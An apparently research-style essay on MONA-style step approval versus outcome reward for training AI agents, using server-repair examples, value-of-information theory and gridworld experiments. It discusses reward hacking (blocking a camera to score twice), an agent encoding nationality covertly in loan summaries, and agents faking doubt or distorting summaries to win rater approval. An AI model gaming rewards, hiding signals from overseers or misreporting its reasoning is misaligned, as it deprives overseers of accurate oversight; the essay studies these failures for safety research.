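The approach also works on a larger scale. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a DPT-style network on 209 control tasks, including robot movement, driving and heating buildings, with labels from demonstrators that were already good at each task. When the network started 46 new tasks without any record, it did about as well in eight of ten domains as when it received demonstrations. Its choice of actions became narrower as it received more data about a task, as one would expect of a belief that is becoming more certain. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at using what they find but still limited at exploring.

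A narrowing choice of actions is weak evidence of proper belief updating, though, because many other rules would produce it. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested the claim directly on three kinds of bandit problem. The order of past results carries no information in these problems, so sorting the results by size should not change how a posterior sampler chooses, but it changed how DPT chose. The researchers then built two variants that also predict rewards, and had them simulate further results. Simulated results add no new information, so on average they should leave a Bayesian's probabilities unchanged, but the variants' probabilities drifted in nearly every test. Making DPT insensitive to order by design did not fix the other violations.

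Some of the same networks still performed about as well as Thompson sampling. This is mostly reassuring for the web shop, because an agent can choose good repairs without being an exact Bayesian. But the order in which it reads two logs might affect which repair it chooses.

### What the agent and the rater have to see

An observation can change a later step only if the agent still has access to it at that step. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, interrupted a bandit problem halfway through with a stretch of irrelevant steps. A network with a short input window lost its earlier results and had to start exploring again from scratch. A network that compressed old history into a small memory kept those results and did as well as the algorithm it had learned from, even after interruptions longer than those in training.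 An agent that read the server log hundreds of steps ago needs a similar memory, or it has to read the log again.

The agent also has to read the observation correctly. If it mistakes a warning about a backup disk for one about the main disk, a rater who reads the same log correctly will mark down the resulting repair, and training will correct the habit. If the rater makes the same mistake, training will strengthen the habit, and after training there may be nobody to notice such mistakes.

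The rater's access to the history matters even more. Suppose the log shows an expired certificate, but the rater sees only the agent's proposed repairs. The rater still thinks a full disk is the more likely cause, so renewing the certificate scores 0.4 and freeing up disk space scores 0.6. Training then teaches the agent to free up disk space whatever the log shows. In this case the critic is right, because the agent acts as if it knew no more than its rater. The agent could summarise the log for the rater, but then its score would depend on how convincing the summary is, which gives it an incentive to distort the summary.

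A rater who sees more than the agent causes a different problem. If the rater has already looked up the cause of a fault, reading the log seems to them like a waste of time and the correct repair seems obvious. An agent trained on those scores would learn to guess the repair without reading the log.

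## Whether a rater can judge what an observation is worth

Since myopic training gives an agent no credit for being better informed later, the rater's approval has to reward investigating. In the earlier outage, the cause is either a full disk (60%) or an expired certificate (40%). Guessing that the disk is full brings an average immediate reward of 0.6, while reading the log brings −0.1. The approval for reading has to exceed the approval for guessing by more than 0.7, or training will teach the agent to guess. A rater who understands this outage can easily give reading that much more approval, because the agent can always make the right repair, worth 1, after reading the log, but can do nothing useful after a guess. If the rater gives reading an approval of 1 and guessing 0, the totals are 0.9 for reading and 0.6 for guessing. In less obvious cases, the rater needs a way to work out what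 an observation is worth.

### The value of information

The decision theorist Ronald Howard set out the standard answer in 1966. If an observation costs c and could turn out to be any of several values x, its value is

VOI = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ Σₕ P(h | x) V(a, h) − maxₐ Σₕ P(h) V(a, h) − c

The first term is what the agent can expect if it sees x and then takes the best step for that x. The second is what it can expect if it takes the best step without seeing x. For the log, this gives the same 0.3 as before (1 − 0.6 − 0.1).

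The formula becomes much harder to use when the agent can make several observations in a row, because the value of the first depends on what the agent might look at next. Powell and Frazier (2008), in *Optimal Learning*, give the equation for the best possible sequence of measurements, but describe it as virtually impossible to solve even for very small problems. In practice people use shortcuts. One of these is the knowledge gradient, which values each measurement as if it were the last:

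KG(x) = E[Vⁿ⁺¹ − Vⁿ | measure x next]

Here Vⁿ is the value of the option that looks best after n measurements. The rule is to take the measurement expected to increase Vⁿ the most, then recalculate. A company choosing among cholesterol drugs, for example, would consider how likely each test is to change its choice for the better and by how much, then run the test with the largest expected improvement.

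Powell and Frazier call the knowledge-gradient rule myopic because it limits how far ahead someone calculates. Myopic training instead limits how far back a score can reinforce earlier steps, so a MONA rater may look ahead as far as they like. Still, a busy rater will probably ask something close to the knowledge-gradient question of whether this one reading would help.

### Two readings that are useless separately

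Suppose the fault lies between two servers that exchange data. Each server independently runs the old or the new version of a protocol, with equal probability. Which of two repairs is right depends on whether the versions match. The right repair gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0. Checking a server's version subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

| Plan | Chance of the right repair | Expected result |
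|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Check one server, then guess | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Check both servers | 1 | 0.8 |

The right repair depends on whether the two servers match, which is the exclusive-or of two fair bits. Checking one server doesn't help, because the other is still equally likely to match it or differ from it. The knowledge gradient of the first check is therefore 0, less than the 0.1 penalty for checking, so a rater who values steps this way will prefer an immediate guess. The agent then earns 0.5 instead of the 0.8 it would earn by checking both. If the agent had already checked one server, the same rater would value the second check at 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and approve it.

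More servers make this worse. If there are four, and the repair depends on whether an odd or even number run the new version, checking all four earns 0.6. That is still better than guessing, but the first three checks are worth nothing until the agent makes the fourth.

Few real faults work like this, but a milder form of the problem is common. Suppose a rater is 85% sure that the cause is a full disk rather than an expired certificate, and a test points to the true cause 80% of the time. If one test points to the certificate, the probability that it has expired rises from 15% to 41%, which is not enough to change the repair. If a second, independent test gives the same result, the probability rises to 74%, and the agent should renew the certificate. Running two tests raises the share of correct repairs from 85% to about 91%, but one test alone leaves it at 85%. Krause and Guestrin (2014),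 in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, explain intuitively that the value of information can grow as observations accumulate because it may take several to convince someone to change course. They prove that this can happen even in very simple models, where the observations are independent once the cause is known.

The rater can avoid the mistake by judging the first check as part of a plan. The agent can help by proposing the whole plan, "check both versions and compare them", which a rater can recognise as sensible without having thought of it. The developers could also let the agent make both checks in one step and give them one score. Otherwise the rater has to look ahead as many steps as there are observations to combine.

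### When it is enough to look one step ahead

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identify a large class of problems in which short-sighted choices are provably good. The condition is a form of diminishing returns. Let Δ(x | o) be the expected benefit of making observation x after history o. The problem is adaptive submodular if

Δ(x | o) ≥ Δ(x | o′)

whenever o′ contains everything in o and possibly more. If, in addition, no observation has a negative expected benefit, an agent that always picks the observation with the largest immediate benefit will get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best policy could get with the same number of observations. The two servers violate the condition, because the second check is worth 0.5 before costs if it comes after the first and nothing if it comes before. Without the condition, Golovin and Krause show that some problems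 are extremely hard to solve even approximately.

Whether the condition holds depends on how benefit is measured. In diagnosis, the total probability of the causes that a test rules out has diminishing returns, even though the value of the resulting repair may not. A rater could therefore ask how many possible causes a reading would eliminate rather than whether it would improve the next repair. In the example with two servers, the first check eliminates two of the four combinations of versions, so this rater would approve it. But the rater might also keep approving checks that distinguish between causes without affecting the choice of repair.

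*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) gives a more precise score. It lists every pair of possibilities that require different decisions, and credits a test for each pair where it rules out at least one member. The two servers have four such pairs. The first check earns credit for three and the second for the last, so returns diminish again and the greedy choice is right. Testing stops once all the remaining possibilities require the same repair. The average cost is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum, and that factor depends on the probability of the rarest possibility. Chen, Javdani and colleagues, in *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information*, likewise replace the value of information with a score that has diminishing returns, because choosing tests greedily by the value of information itself performs poorly.

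A patient rater could apply such a score without planning far ahead. But these guarantees all assume that the scorer starts with the right probabilities. In step approval, the rater and the agent each have their own probabilities, and the rater can't see the agent's.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes considers the difficulty of judging what an observation is worth a fundamental problem. In one of his examples, an agent is working on cheaper lidar, the laser sensors some cars use to measure distance. It proposes spending $225 on the official American standard for laser safety because it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain pulses. Whether the purchase is worthwhile depends on whether the agent really is unsure, since it may already have worked out the answer from other things it has read. The agent's claim to be unsure is weak evidence, because it is trained to write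 whatever the rater will score highly. If people could read the agent's uncertainty directly from its network, they could reward honest reports, but Byrnes assumes that they can't.

The rater can instead ask, "Would I be unsure about this?" Byrnes thinks this is a poor substitute because the agent and the rater may know different things. The agent has been working on the project all along, while the rater may have more time to think about this step, a lifetime of experience, or just a good idea. Byrnes concludes that approval can produce an agent that proposes whatever looks to the rater like it would settle the agent's doubts, but not one that proposes steps because they settle its doubts.

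In another example, an agent designing an aircraft proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. To know whether this question is excellent or pointless, the rater would need to understand the design so far and a good deal of metallurgy. The agent in this example doesn't have the goal of getting the aircraft built, so the rater has to use the scores to distinguish this question from a thousand or a million others that look just as reasonable. Byrnes doubts that a rater could do this without repeating much of the project.

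In the server example, suppose the agent has good grounds for being 95% sure that the disk is full, but the rater still thinks 60%. The rater will approve reading the log, and the agent will earn 0.9 instead of the 0.95 it would have earned by acting at once. Now suppose the agent's 60% is the better estimate and the rater is wrongly 95% sure. The rater will approve freeing up the disk, and the agent will earn 0.6 instead of 0.9. The first mistake loses 0.05 and the second loses 0.3. An unnecessary reading never loses more than the reward that reading itself takes away, while skipping a necessary one can lose as much as a wrong repair does. A rater who doesn't know how much the agent knows should therefore lean towards approving observations that take away little reward.

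This weakens the laser example considerably. If the agent already knew the limit, the company has wasted $225, which is little compared with the cost of designing a sensor it can't legally sell. The bolt example is harder to answer because the rater has to choose between questions. Approving all of them would waste a lot of time, and the supplier would soon stop replying.

Byrnes limits the objection to AI that learns mainly by reinforcement, using a model of the world and a learned sense of what is valuable. He expects powerful future systems to learn this way, and thinks people learn in roughly the same way during their lives. He warns that his argument may not apply to language models, and that he may have missed good counterarguments.

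This limitation matters a great deal, because an agent that learned to ask questions only through approval would get its preferences among possible questions entirely from the rater. A language model, however, has already learned from text by engineers and technicians, most of whom asked questions because they needed the answers. Its first suggestions are therefore likely to be fairly useful, and the rater mainly has to avoid making them worse. This advantage probably shrinks the longer the model is trained on approval, as its habits change towards whatever scores well.

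### Sharing the history, giving reasons and taking larger steps

The simplest reply to Byrnes is to let the rater read the agent's whole history. After forty steps in the web shop, the rater would know nearly as much about the outage as the agent does. But reading the record of months of aircraft design would be a large project in itself. The rater could use other models to search and summarise the record, but would then depend on them to identify why the tempering temperature matters.

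The record also doesn't show what the agent knew before the episode. Developers can estimate this by asking the model the same question several times and seeing whether its answers vary. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, used this idea to create training examples. They collected the different answers Llama 2 gave to the same search query and had GPT-4 write a question to the user to help choose between them. They made a second set of examples from ambiguities that people had marked. After further training, Llama 2 scored 28.3 when it had started from the examples based on its own answers and 25.9 when it had started from the human ones. Llama 3 and Gemma gained less from the examples based on Llama 2's answers, scoring 1.5 and 0.6 points higher than with the human ones.

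These differences are modest, but they support Byrnes's premise that a model is unsure about different things than people are. They also show that developers can partly detect what a model is unsure about without reading its network. The method may work less well for an agent with a lot of approval training. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that, after initial training on text, a model's probabilities tend to match how often it is right, and that training on human preferences removes this match.

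The agent can also give reasons. For example, it might explain that the team can use one laser if the legal limit applies to each pulse, but needs a different one if the limit applies to average power. The rater can check this without knowing what the agent knows, because they only have to judge whether different answers would lead to different designs. The value of information depends on this and on the probabilities.

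An agent that states its reasons may learn to fake doubt, though. Under outcome reward, an agent that pretends to be unsure about the server loses 0.1 for each unnecessary reading and gains nothing. Under step approval, the rater scores the step before anyone sees whether the reading was useful, so a convincing false doubt isn't penalized in this way. Byrnes expects the agent's explanations to become more and more elaborate and eventually to include false statements wherever the rater can't check them. He agrees that this is much less dangerous than an agent that manipulates people into helping it escape. A rater can limit the problem by giving credit only for claims that someone can check, such as that the answer is missing from the record and that it would change the design, and none for the agent's statement that it feels unsure.

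A third reply is to make the steps larger. In Karnofsky's version of the proposal, the agent may consult a stored copy of the internet while it thinks. If the laser standard is in that copy, the agent can read it before making its next proposal, and nobody has to decide what reading it is worth. If reading it leads to a better proposal, the whole step scores higher, so the agent has an incentive to be well informed within a step. A member of the MONA team similarly suggested steps of perhaps 100 actions, instead of single clicks, for agents that operate a computer.

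This works well for documents, copies of logs and anything else the agent can look at without affecting the world. It doesn't work for the bolt supplier, because the agent has to send an email before it can read an answer. If a step included both the email and the reply, training could reward the agent for pressuring or misleading the supplier when that made the final proposal look better. The developers chose step approval to prevent that kind of plan. For questions to people, experiments on equipment and purchases, the rater still has to judge the observation in advance.

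### A rater who already knows the answer

If a rater looks up the cause of an outage before scoring the agent's steps, the amount of harm depends on how the rater scores. Suppose the rater gives a score of 1 to the best step and 0 to any other. The agent doesn't know the cause when it chooses its first step, so what it learns depends on each step's average score across many outages.

| First step | Score if the disk is full (0.6) | Score if the certificate has expired (0.4) | Average |
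|---|---|---|---|
| Free up the disk | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Renew the certificate | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Read the log, if only the best step scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the log, if the score predicts the final result | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If only the best step scores, the agent learns to free up the disk without looking, and earns 0.6 instead of 0.9. The last row shows that the rater's knowledge doesn't have to cause this. If the rater scores each step by how well the episode is likely to go from there, reading the log gets 0.9 every time. That is slightly less than the correct repair gets and much more than the wrong one gets, so reading the log has the highest average. An informed rater can do little harm if they treat looking as a small delay and remember that the agent doesn't know the answer.

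Comparisons between steps don't record how much better one step is than the other. An informed rater prefers freeing up the disk in 60% of outages and reading the log in the other 40%. A reward model that learns from these choices will rank freeing up the disk higher, because the choices don't show that reading the log is only 0.1 worse in the 60% and 0.9 better in the 40%.

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) study the same problem in agents that copy a teacher. They prove that if the teacher sees more than the student, a perfect learner ends up averaging the teacher's choices over all the situations that look the same to the student. DPT learns the same kind of average from its labels.

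They call the resulting difference between the student and the teacher the imitation gap. One of their examples has several doors. The first opens with a code, which the student can learn by trial and error, and gives a reward of 1. Of the others, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and their positions change each time. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The student can't know, so it learns to open one of the uncoded doors at random. With four doors in total, its average reward is −2/3. In the experiment, agents that only copied the teacher scored −0.59, below the 1 they could have got by opening the first door.

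In another example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and it can see only a short distance. Its best plan is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. A teacher who can see the goal walks straight to it, so it never demonstrates this search. The teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so the student learns to pick a direction at random at each square. If each end is ten squares away and the student sees one square ahead, it takes 91 moves on average to reach the goal, compared with 19 under the best plan.

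In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues then varied how far the teacher and the student could see. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw as far as they did, and much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further. The largest differences did not always give the worst results. For step approval, this suggests that raters who choose or label the best step should work from the agent's own record and not look up the cause first.

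Their own solution was to let the student copy the teacher only where the student could predict the teacher's actions, and learn from reward everywhere else. That agent reached the full score of 1 in the door task. This solution can't work with step approval because it relies on outcome reward exactly where the teacher has information that the student lacks.

### Experiments with clarifying questions

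When a user's request is ambiguous, an assistant can gather information by asking what the user means, and researchers have compared ways of scoring this step. Raters usually see the conversation so far and choose between possible next replies. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this makes raters favour complete answers that assume one meaning over clarifying questions. The comparison problem from the server example could contribute. If a question is about football and most raters have the same sport in mind, a direct answer about that sport will win most comparisons, even if asking would serve all users better.

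They tested this on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous and had 3.7 accepted answers on average. They first trained three small language models to ask clarifying questions. Each model then wrote several clarifying questions for the same request and was trained further to prefer the better ones, according to one of two kinds of label. One kind came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million judgements of single replies. For the other, a simulated user with a particular answer in mind replied to the clarifying question, the model gave its final answer, and a program checked whether the two answers matched. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many of the expected answers a model found with how many of its answers were correct.

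| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on preferences | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Labels from the single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Labels from simulated future turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The reward model noticeably improved one of the three models and made another slightly worse, while the simulated conversations improved all three by five points or more. Since the training compared different clarifying questions, it tested whether the labels could identify the most useful one. This is the same kind of choice as in Byrnes's bolt example, and ratings of single replies did poorly at it. The details of the simulation also mattered. When the researchers simulated the user's reply but scored a question by how probable it made the expected answers, Llama 2 reached only 27.2, less than with the reward model.

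Deciding whether to ask at all was harder. When a version of Llama 2 could either ask or answer directly, it asked 56% of the time. It was right about when to answer directly in 61.9% of cases, compared with 55.4% for random choices at the same rate.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used simulated conversations for longer tasks: editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. The researchers scored each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue. The score combined how close the final result came to a reference solution, a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. In one example, a user requests a function that splits a text file into words. The first reply provides code but wrongly assumes that the user wants some words removed. The second contains only questions about this and other details. A model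 rated the first reply higher for immediate helpfulness. Both replies scored zero against the reference solution, because the first was wrong and the second did not yet give an answer. When the researchers simulated two or three more turns, the second reply scored much higher.

Across the three tasks, this training improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the best alternative, the same model instructed to ask questions. The absolute figures were still low, with the share of code that passed its tests rising from 11% to 13% or 14%, depending on the training algorithm. When the researchers trained the model on document editing with the same combined score but no simulated future turns, it did worse, so looking ahead was probably responsible for much of the improvement.

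In a separate test on conversations about a text, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but also in about 28% of clear cases, up from about 10%. These unneeded questions resemble the minor mistake in the server example, but users have limited patience. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model, compared with the original, increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they needed by 10.4%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

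Both teams took their labels from reference answers and simulated outcomes, so the scores contained information that a rater in the web shop would not have. A MONA rater has to predict, before the user replies, which question will be most useful, and neither team asked a person or a model to do this. The poor labels came from judging how good a reply looked on its own, and a rater asked to think ahead might do considerably better. Researchers could test this by having raters rank Zhang and colleagues' clarifying questions before the simulated users reply, then training a model on those rankings.

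## What planning skill observations cannot supply

An agent that has read the log knows more than its rater did when the episode began, but its plans still come from training that never credits an early step for a later success. Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about how good those plans can become. In both, the agent always picks the step with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval.

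### How good a myopic agent can become

Let V\*(s) be the average reward that the best possible policy would still collect from situation s. Suppose the approval for a step is the average of V\* over the situations s′ that the step might lead to. The agent then picks the step a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[V\*(s′)]

If the rater scores each step by the value of taking it and then playing perfectly, a myopic agent that maximises approval of each step is optimal. Farquhar and colleagues call this an existence proof, because it shows that limiting credit to a single step doesn't by itself rule out any good plan. However, the rater would have to know these values.

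The other theorem needs only an expert, who may be far from perfect. Let V_π(s) be the average reward the expert would still collect from situation s. The approval for a step is the average of V_π(s′) over the situations s′ it may lead to, which is the value of taking the step and then handing the task over to the expert. From every situation, the agent then earns at least as much on average as the expert would. This is because the agent can always copy the expert's next step, and it picks a different one only if doing so and then handing over would be at least as good. By the policy improvement theorem, making all these choices together never lowers the average total. The agent can therefore do better than a perfect imitator of the expert, by improving on the expert's choices one step at a time.

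Both theorems assume that the agent knows its situation completely, but they also cover hidden facts if the situation is defined as the history of the episode. Suppose that the expert in the earlier outage, where there is a 60% chance that the disk is full, does not know the cause. The expert always makes the right repair after reading the log, but is impatient and, left alone, would free up disk space without reading it first.

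| First step | Average immediate reward | Value of handing over to the expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free up the disk | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Renew the certificate | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Read the log | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The expert would earn 0.6. An agent trained on these totals reads the log and earns 0.9, the most anyone could earn without knowing the cause in advance. The expert's ignorance of the cause does not lower the 1 in the last row, but it would be lower if the expert read the log poorly. If the expert chose the right repair only 65% of the time after reading the log, the total for reading would be 0.55 and the agent would learn to guess, even if the agent itself could use the log perfectly. The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on how well the expert acts on new information, not on what the expert knew at the start.

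That is a good answer to the critic, but the assumptions are strong. The approval has to equal what the expert would really achieve from each history, including histories the expert has never met. An expert who overrates a repair will supply an opinion instead. If every approval is wrong by at most ε, the agent may prefer a step that is up to 2ε worse than the expert's, because the rater can overrate one step and underrate the other. Over an episode of T steps, the guarantee weakens to

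V_agent ≥ V_π − 2εT

In a forty-step repair worth 1, rating errors of 0.01 per step could reduce that value by 0.8 in the worst case. Random errors would do much less damage, but a rater who makes the same mistake at every step could come closer to the worst case.

The theorems also assume perfect optimisation, which no real training run achieves. They guarantee "at least as much" only of the reward the designers wrote down, so if that reward is wrong, the guarantee does not cover what the designers wanted.

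### Steps that look bad and results that come late

Suppose an overloaded database is slowing the web shop down, and the agent proposes turning away a tenth of the customers for ten minutes so that the database can catch up. The rater sees only lost sales and gives the step a low score. If the agent does it anyway and the shop recovers, the agent can observe the recovery and use it to choose what to do next. But the low score stands, and training makes the agent less likely to try this step again. Eventually the agent stops trying it, so there is no longer a recovery to observe.

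An agent trained on outcome reward chooses its steps partly at random, so it will occasionally turn customers away, and those episodes will earn more. Training then strengthens that step even though the rater never understood it, much as AlphaGo learned Move 37. Under step approval, Byrnes expects long, AI-assisted audits to get some of these steps approved, but not all. The agent may also explain its plan before the rater scores it, so step approval mainly loses plans whose merits the agent can't put into words, or whose explanation the rater can't follow or doesn't believe.

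Other results arrive after the episode is over. A repair may hold for the hour the agent spends on it and fail a week later, so no observation during that hour shows the failure. With outcome reward, the developers can wait and apply the score afterwards. Ngo points out that an agent working in the real world for a month could receive rewards for what it did a month ago, and that it is easier to judge a speech after seeing the audience's reaction, or a startup idea after someone has built the company. Ngo accepts that this stops working for plans that take years or decades, where people have to score predictions whichever method they use. Outcome reward therefore has its largest advantage over approval when the delay is longer than the episode but short enough for the developers to wait.

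### Trials that the agent cannot repeat

If a wrong repair wipes the only copy of the customers' orders, the agent will see that the orders are gone but can't use this knowledge to save them. In the earlier example of repairs X and Y, a rater's preference for X lost 0.6 per outage when a second attempt was impossible.

Each episode contains only one such trial, but outcome credit pools results from different episodes, which an observation within one episode cannot do. As long as the agent tries both X and Y, outcome credit will reveal the large difference between them after a few dozen outages.

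When an agent is trained on real outcomes, every failed trial harms someone. Developers would therefore want to run such training in a simulation, where Ngo expects almost all training on outcomes to take place. A simulated server can lose its data a thousand times without harming anyone, but what the agent learns is only as good as the simulation. Outcome credit adds very little for an event that happens once and that nobody can simulate well, such as a company's entry into a new market, because the agent has no repeated trials to learn from.

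### Designing a long investigation

The theorem about the expert shows why long investigations are difficult. In the earlier example with two servers, the right repair depends on whether their versions match, each check subtracts 0.1, and checking only one server is useless. Suppose the expert makes the right repair when both versions are known and otherwise guesses, which earns 0.5. Checking one server and then handing over to this expert is worth −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so the agent learns to guess at the start. If it already knew one version, it would check the other, since −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. That would improve on the expert, but the agent never reaches this situation because it doesn't make the first check.

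The developers could repeat the training with the improved agent as the expert. Handing over after one check would now be worth 0.9, so the first check would be worth 0.8 and the agent would make it. With four servers, this would take four rounds, because each round adds only one check to the plan. Somebody would also have to start the agent in half-finished investigations and predict accurately how well each new version would continue. The extra rounds, special starting points and predictions are unnecessary if a rater approves the first check as part of a plan.

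Outcome credit does something like these rounds automatically. When the agent has made one check, a second raises its average result from 0.4 to 0.8, so training strengthens the second check. Once the agent follows the first check with the second more than a quarter of the time, the first check's average result rises above 0.5 and it becomes worthwhile too. No rater has to understand why, but the agent does have to make both checks now and then. If it makes each possible check 10% of the time, it will check both servers in 1% of episodes, and all four in the larger example in only one episode in ten thousand. Without some prior knowledge of what is worth checking, an agent trained on outcome credit can take a very long time to find such a plan.

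Byrnes illustrates the incentive with an office worker who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end when they press "Send". The boss will then judge the email on how sensible it looked. The world doesn't end, but the worker believes the same about the next email. Even a lazy employee in real life cares a little about next week's meeting, whereas this worker's only reason to make next week's work easier is that the boss might approve.

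Byrnes notes that training on approval rewards an agent for planning well within a step, trying new ways of thinking and noticing what it is confused about, because all of these lead to better proposals. An agent can therefore become a skilled planner. But it gets no feedback on whether its investigations found anything, so it may mainly learn to design investigations that look thorough.

### Small regularities

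Suppose two repairs succeed in 80% and 82% of outages. If someone starts out undecided about which is better, seeing one succeed raises the probability that it is the better repair from 50% to only 50.6%. By the usual statistical standards, telling the two apart takes about 6,000 outages with each. No agent will notice the difference during a single episode, and a rater who relies on experience probably won't either.

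If one of two repairs succeeds slightly more often, it receives slightly more outcome reward on average, and the difference adds up over many updates even if nobody has measured the success rates or suspects that they differ. Much of an experienced repairer's intuition may consist of such regularities. An agent trained on approval gets only those that the rater already has or that the model learned before this training.

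The loan experiment shows both the strength and the danger of this mechanism. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the new summary presented the same income and expenses less favourably. Early in training, an untrained copy of the model made decisions from these summaries about as well as the agent did. Later the agent did clearly better, which suggests that its summary and decision steps had adapted to each other. Nobody had described such a code to the agent. It learned the code through outcome credit because using it earned more reward, and it would learn a useful regularity in the same way.

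### Whether a stronger rater would be enough

Ngo argued in 2020 that losses like these would make myopic training uncompetitive. With outcome reward, people only have to recognise a good result, and training identifies which actions led to it. With approval, the supervisor has to predict every mechanism that the agent should learn to use, and so must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more. A simple program could check whether AlphaGo had won. Ngo thinks the project would have taken years or decades longer if its developers had first needed to understand the advantages of each move. For new strategies, people would have to predict the results of each step before judging them, so Ngo would rather let them look at what actually happened.

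Ngo also shows that approval can't express anything that reward can't. For any approval function M(s, a), the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

makes the same policy optimal in ordinary reinforcement learning. Rohin Shah, who later helped to develop MONA, replied that this conversion throws work away. An approval score already contains someone's judgement about which step deserves credit, and an agent that receives the equivalent reward has to work this out again. I.e. the two methods differ mainly in who does the predicting.

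Shah agreed that training an agent on approval is a serious handicap if people can specify the right reward. But nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action, so someone has to predict its effects, and Shah did not want to leave that prediction to an agent whose idea of a good result might be wrong. Shah also expected small errors in a reward to encourage catastrophic behaviour much more easily than small errors in approval.

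Shah suggested that the agent could still learn new strategies if its rater were stronger than it, for instance a person helped by AI models. Such a rater might be too slow to do the task itself, while the agent learns to do it quickly. The agent could then outperform any human without outperforming its rater, and could discover strategies that the rater would have found with enough time. Shah conceded that myopic training has little or no advantage if the agent has to become more capable than its rater. Ngo had also assumed a stronger supervisor, and left the question open until it was clearer how such assistance would work.

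This reply seems most convincing where the rater can reach the answer by thinking. The rules of Go are known, so a sufficiently strong rater could in principle see why a surprising move is good. The same applies to the two servers and to many steps that look bad at first. But thinking alone will not show which of two repairs works 2% more often on a particular company's servers. Even a stronger rater would need records of earlier outages, and there are none for a repair that nobody has tried.

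### More outcome credit or better foresight

In the gridworld Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues varied both the quality of the rater's predictions and the amount of outcome credit. The board is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, loses 0.01 per move and has at most 50 moves. A camera at the opposite end of the row points at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both into the hole.

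To simulate a perfect rater, the researchers wrote a second reward, hidden from the agent, that gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. They calculated the best policy for this reward and used its value in each situation as the approval. They then calculated the agent's policy for different optimisation horizons. A horizon of 1 is MONA. With a horizon of 10, each step also gets credit for the scores of the next nine steps, and a horizon of 50 is ordinary reinforcement learning.

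With perfect approval, the agent with a horizon of 1 pushed in one box and left the camera alone, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it blocked the camera less often than with very noisy approval, so very noisy approval can be less safe than none.

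Developers who want some of the missing planning skill could therefore lengthen the horizon enough to make up for the rater's errors, but not enough for the agent to learn the hack. The safe length depends on how many steps the hack takes. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the more it needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. Outside a gridworld, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious estimate.

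The researchers repeated the comparison with neural networks trained by PPO. Over ten runs of each method, MONA with perfect approval converged on pushing in one box, and ordinary training converged on blocking the camera. They also started MONA from a network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned this in about as many training steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch, so MONA can work even when the agent has already found the hack.

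A longer horizon doesn't always increase the total reward, either. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the agent makes one choice, between an upper and a lower path, and then collects rewards for three steps. These rewards would produce the totals they report:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

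An agent that counts only the first reward takes the upper path and earns 91. An agent that counts two rewards compares −9 with 9, takes the lower path and earns −91. Only an agent that counts all three is sure to choose well. The example shows that a little outcome credit can be worse than none when the important result comes just after the horizon. It doesn't involve approval, however, and a rater with good foresight would prevent the mistake.

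### A rater that had to learn

The perfect approval in these experiments came from a policy that had already solved the task. Heath instead used a learned rater made of two simple classifiers, trained on steps from sampled episodes. One estimates how likely a step is to be part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimates how likely it is to be part of the hack. The approval is the difference between the two estimates.

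| Training | Intended behaviour | Blocking the camera to score twice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with the best learned rater | 11.9% | 0% |

The first two rows come from results the MONA team released, and only the last is a new run. That run had 1,536 training steps, and none of Heath's runs had more than 3,072, compared with about a million in the original. Most settings had only one run. The best agent averaged −0.363 on the hidden reward. An agent that achieves nothing in 50 moves scores −0.5, so this one probably spent most episodes wandering until its moves ran out.

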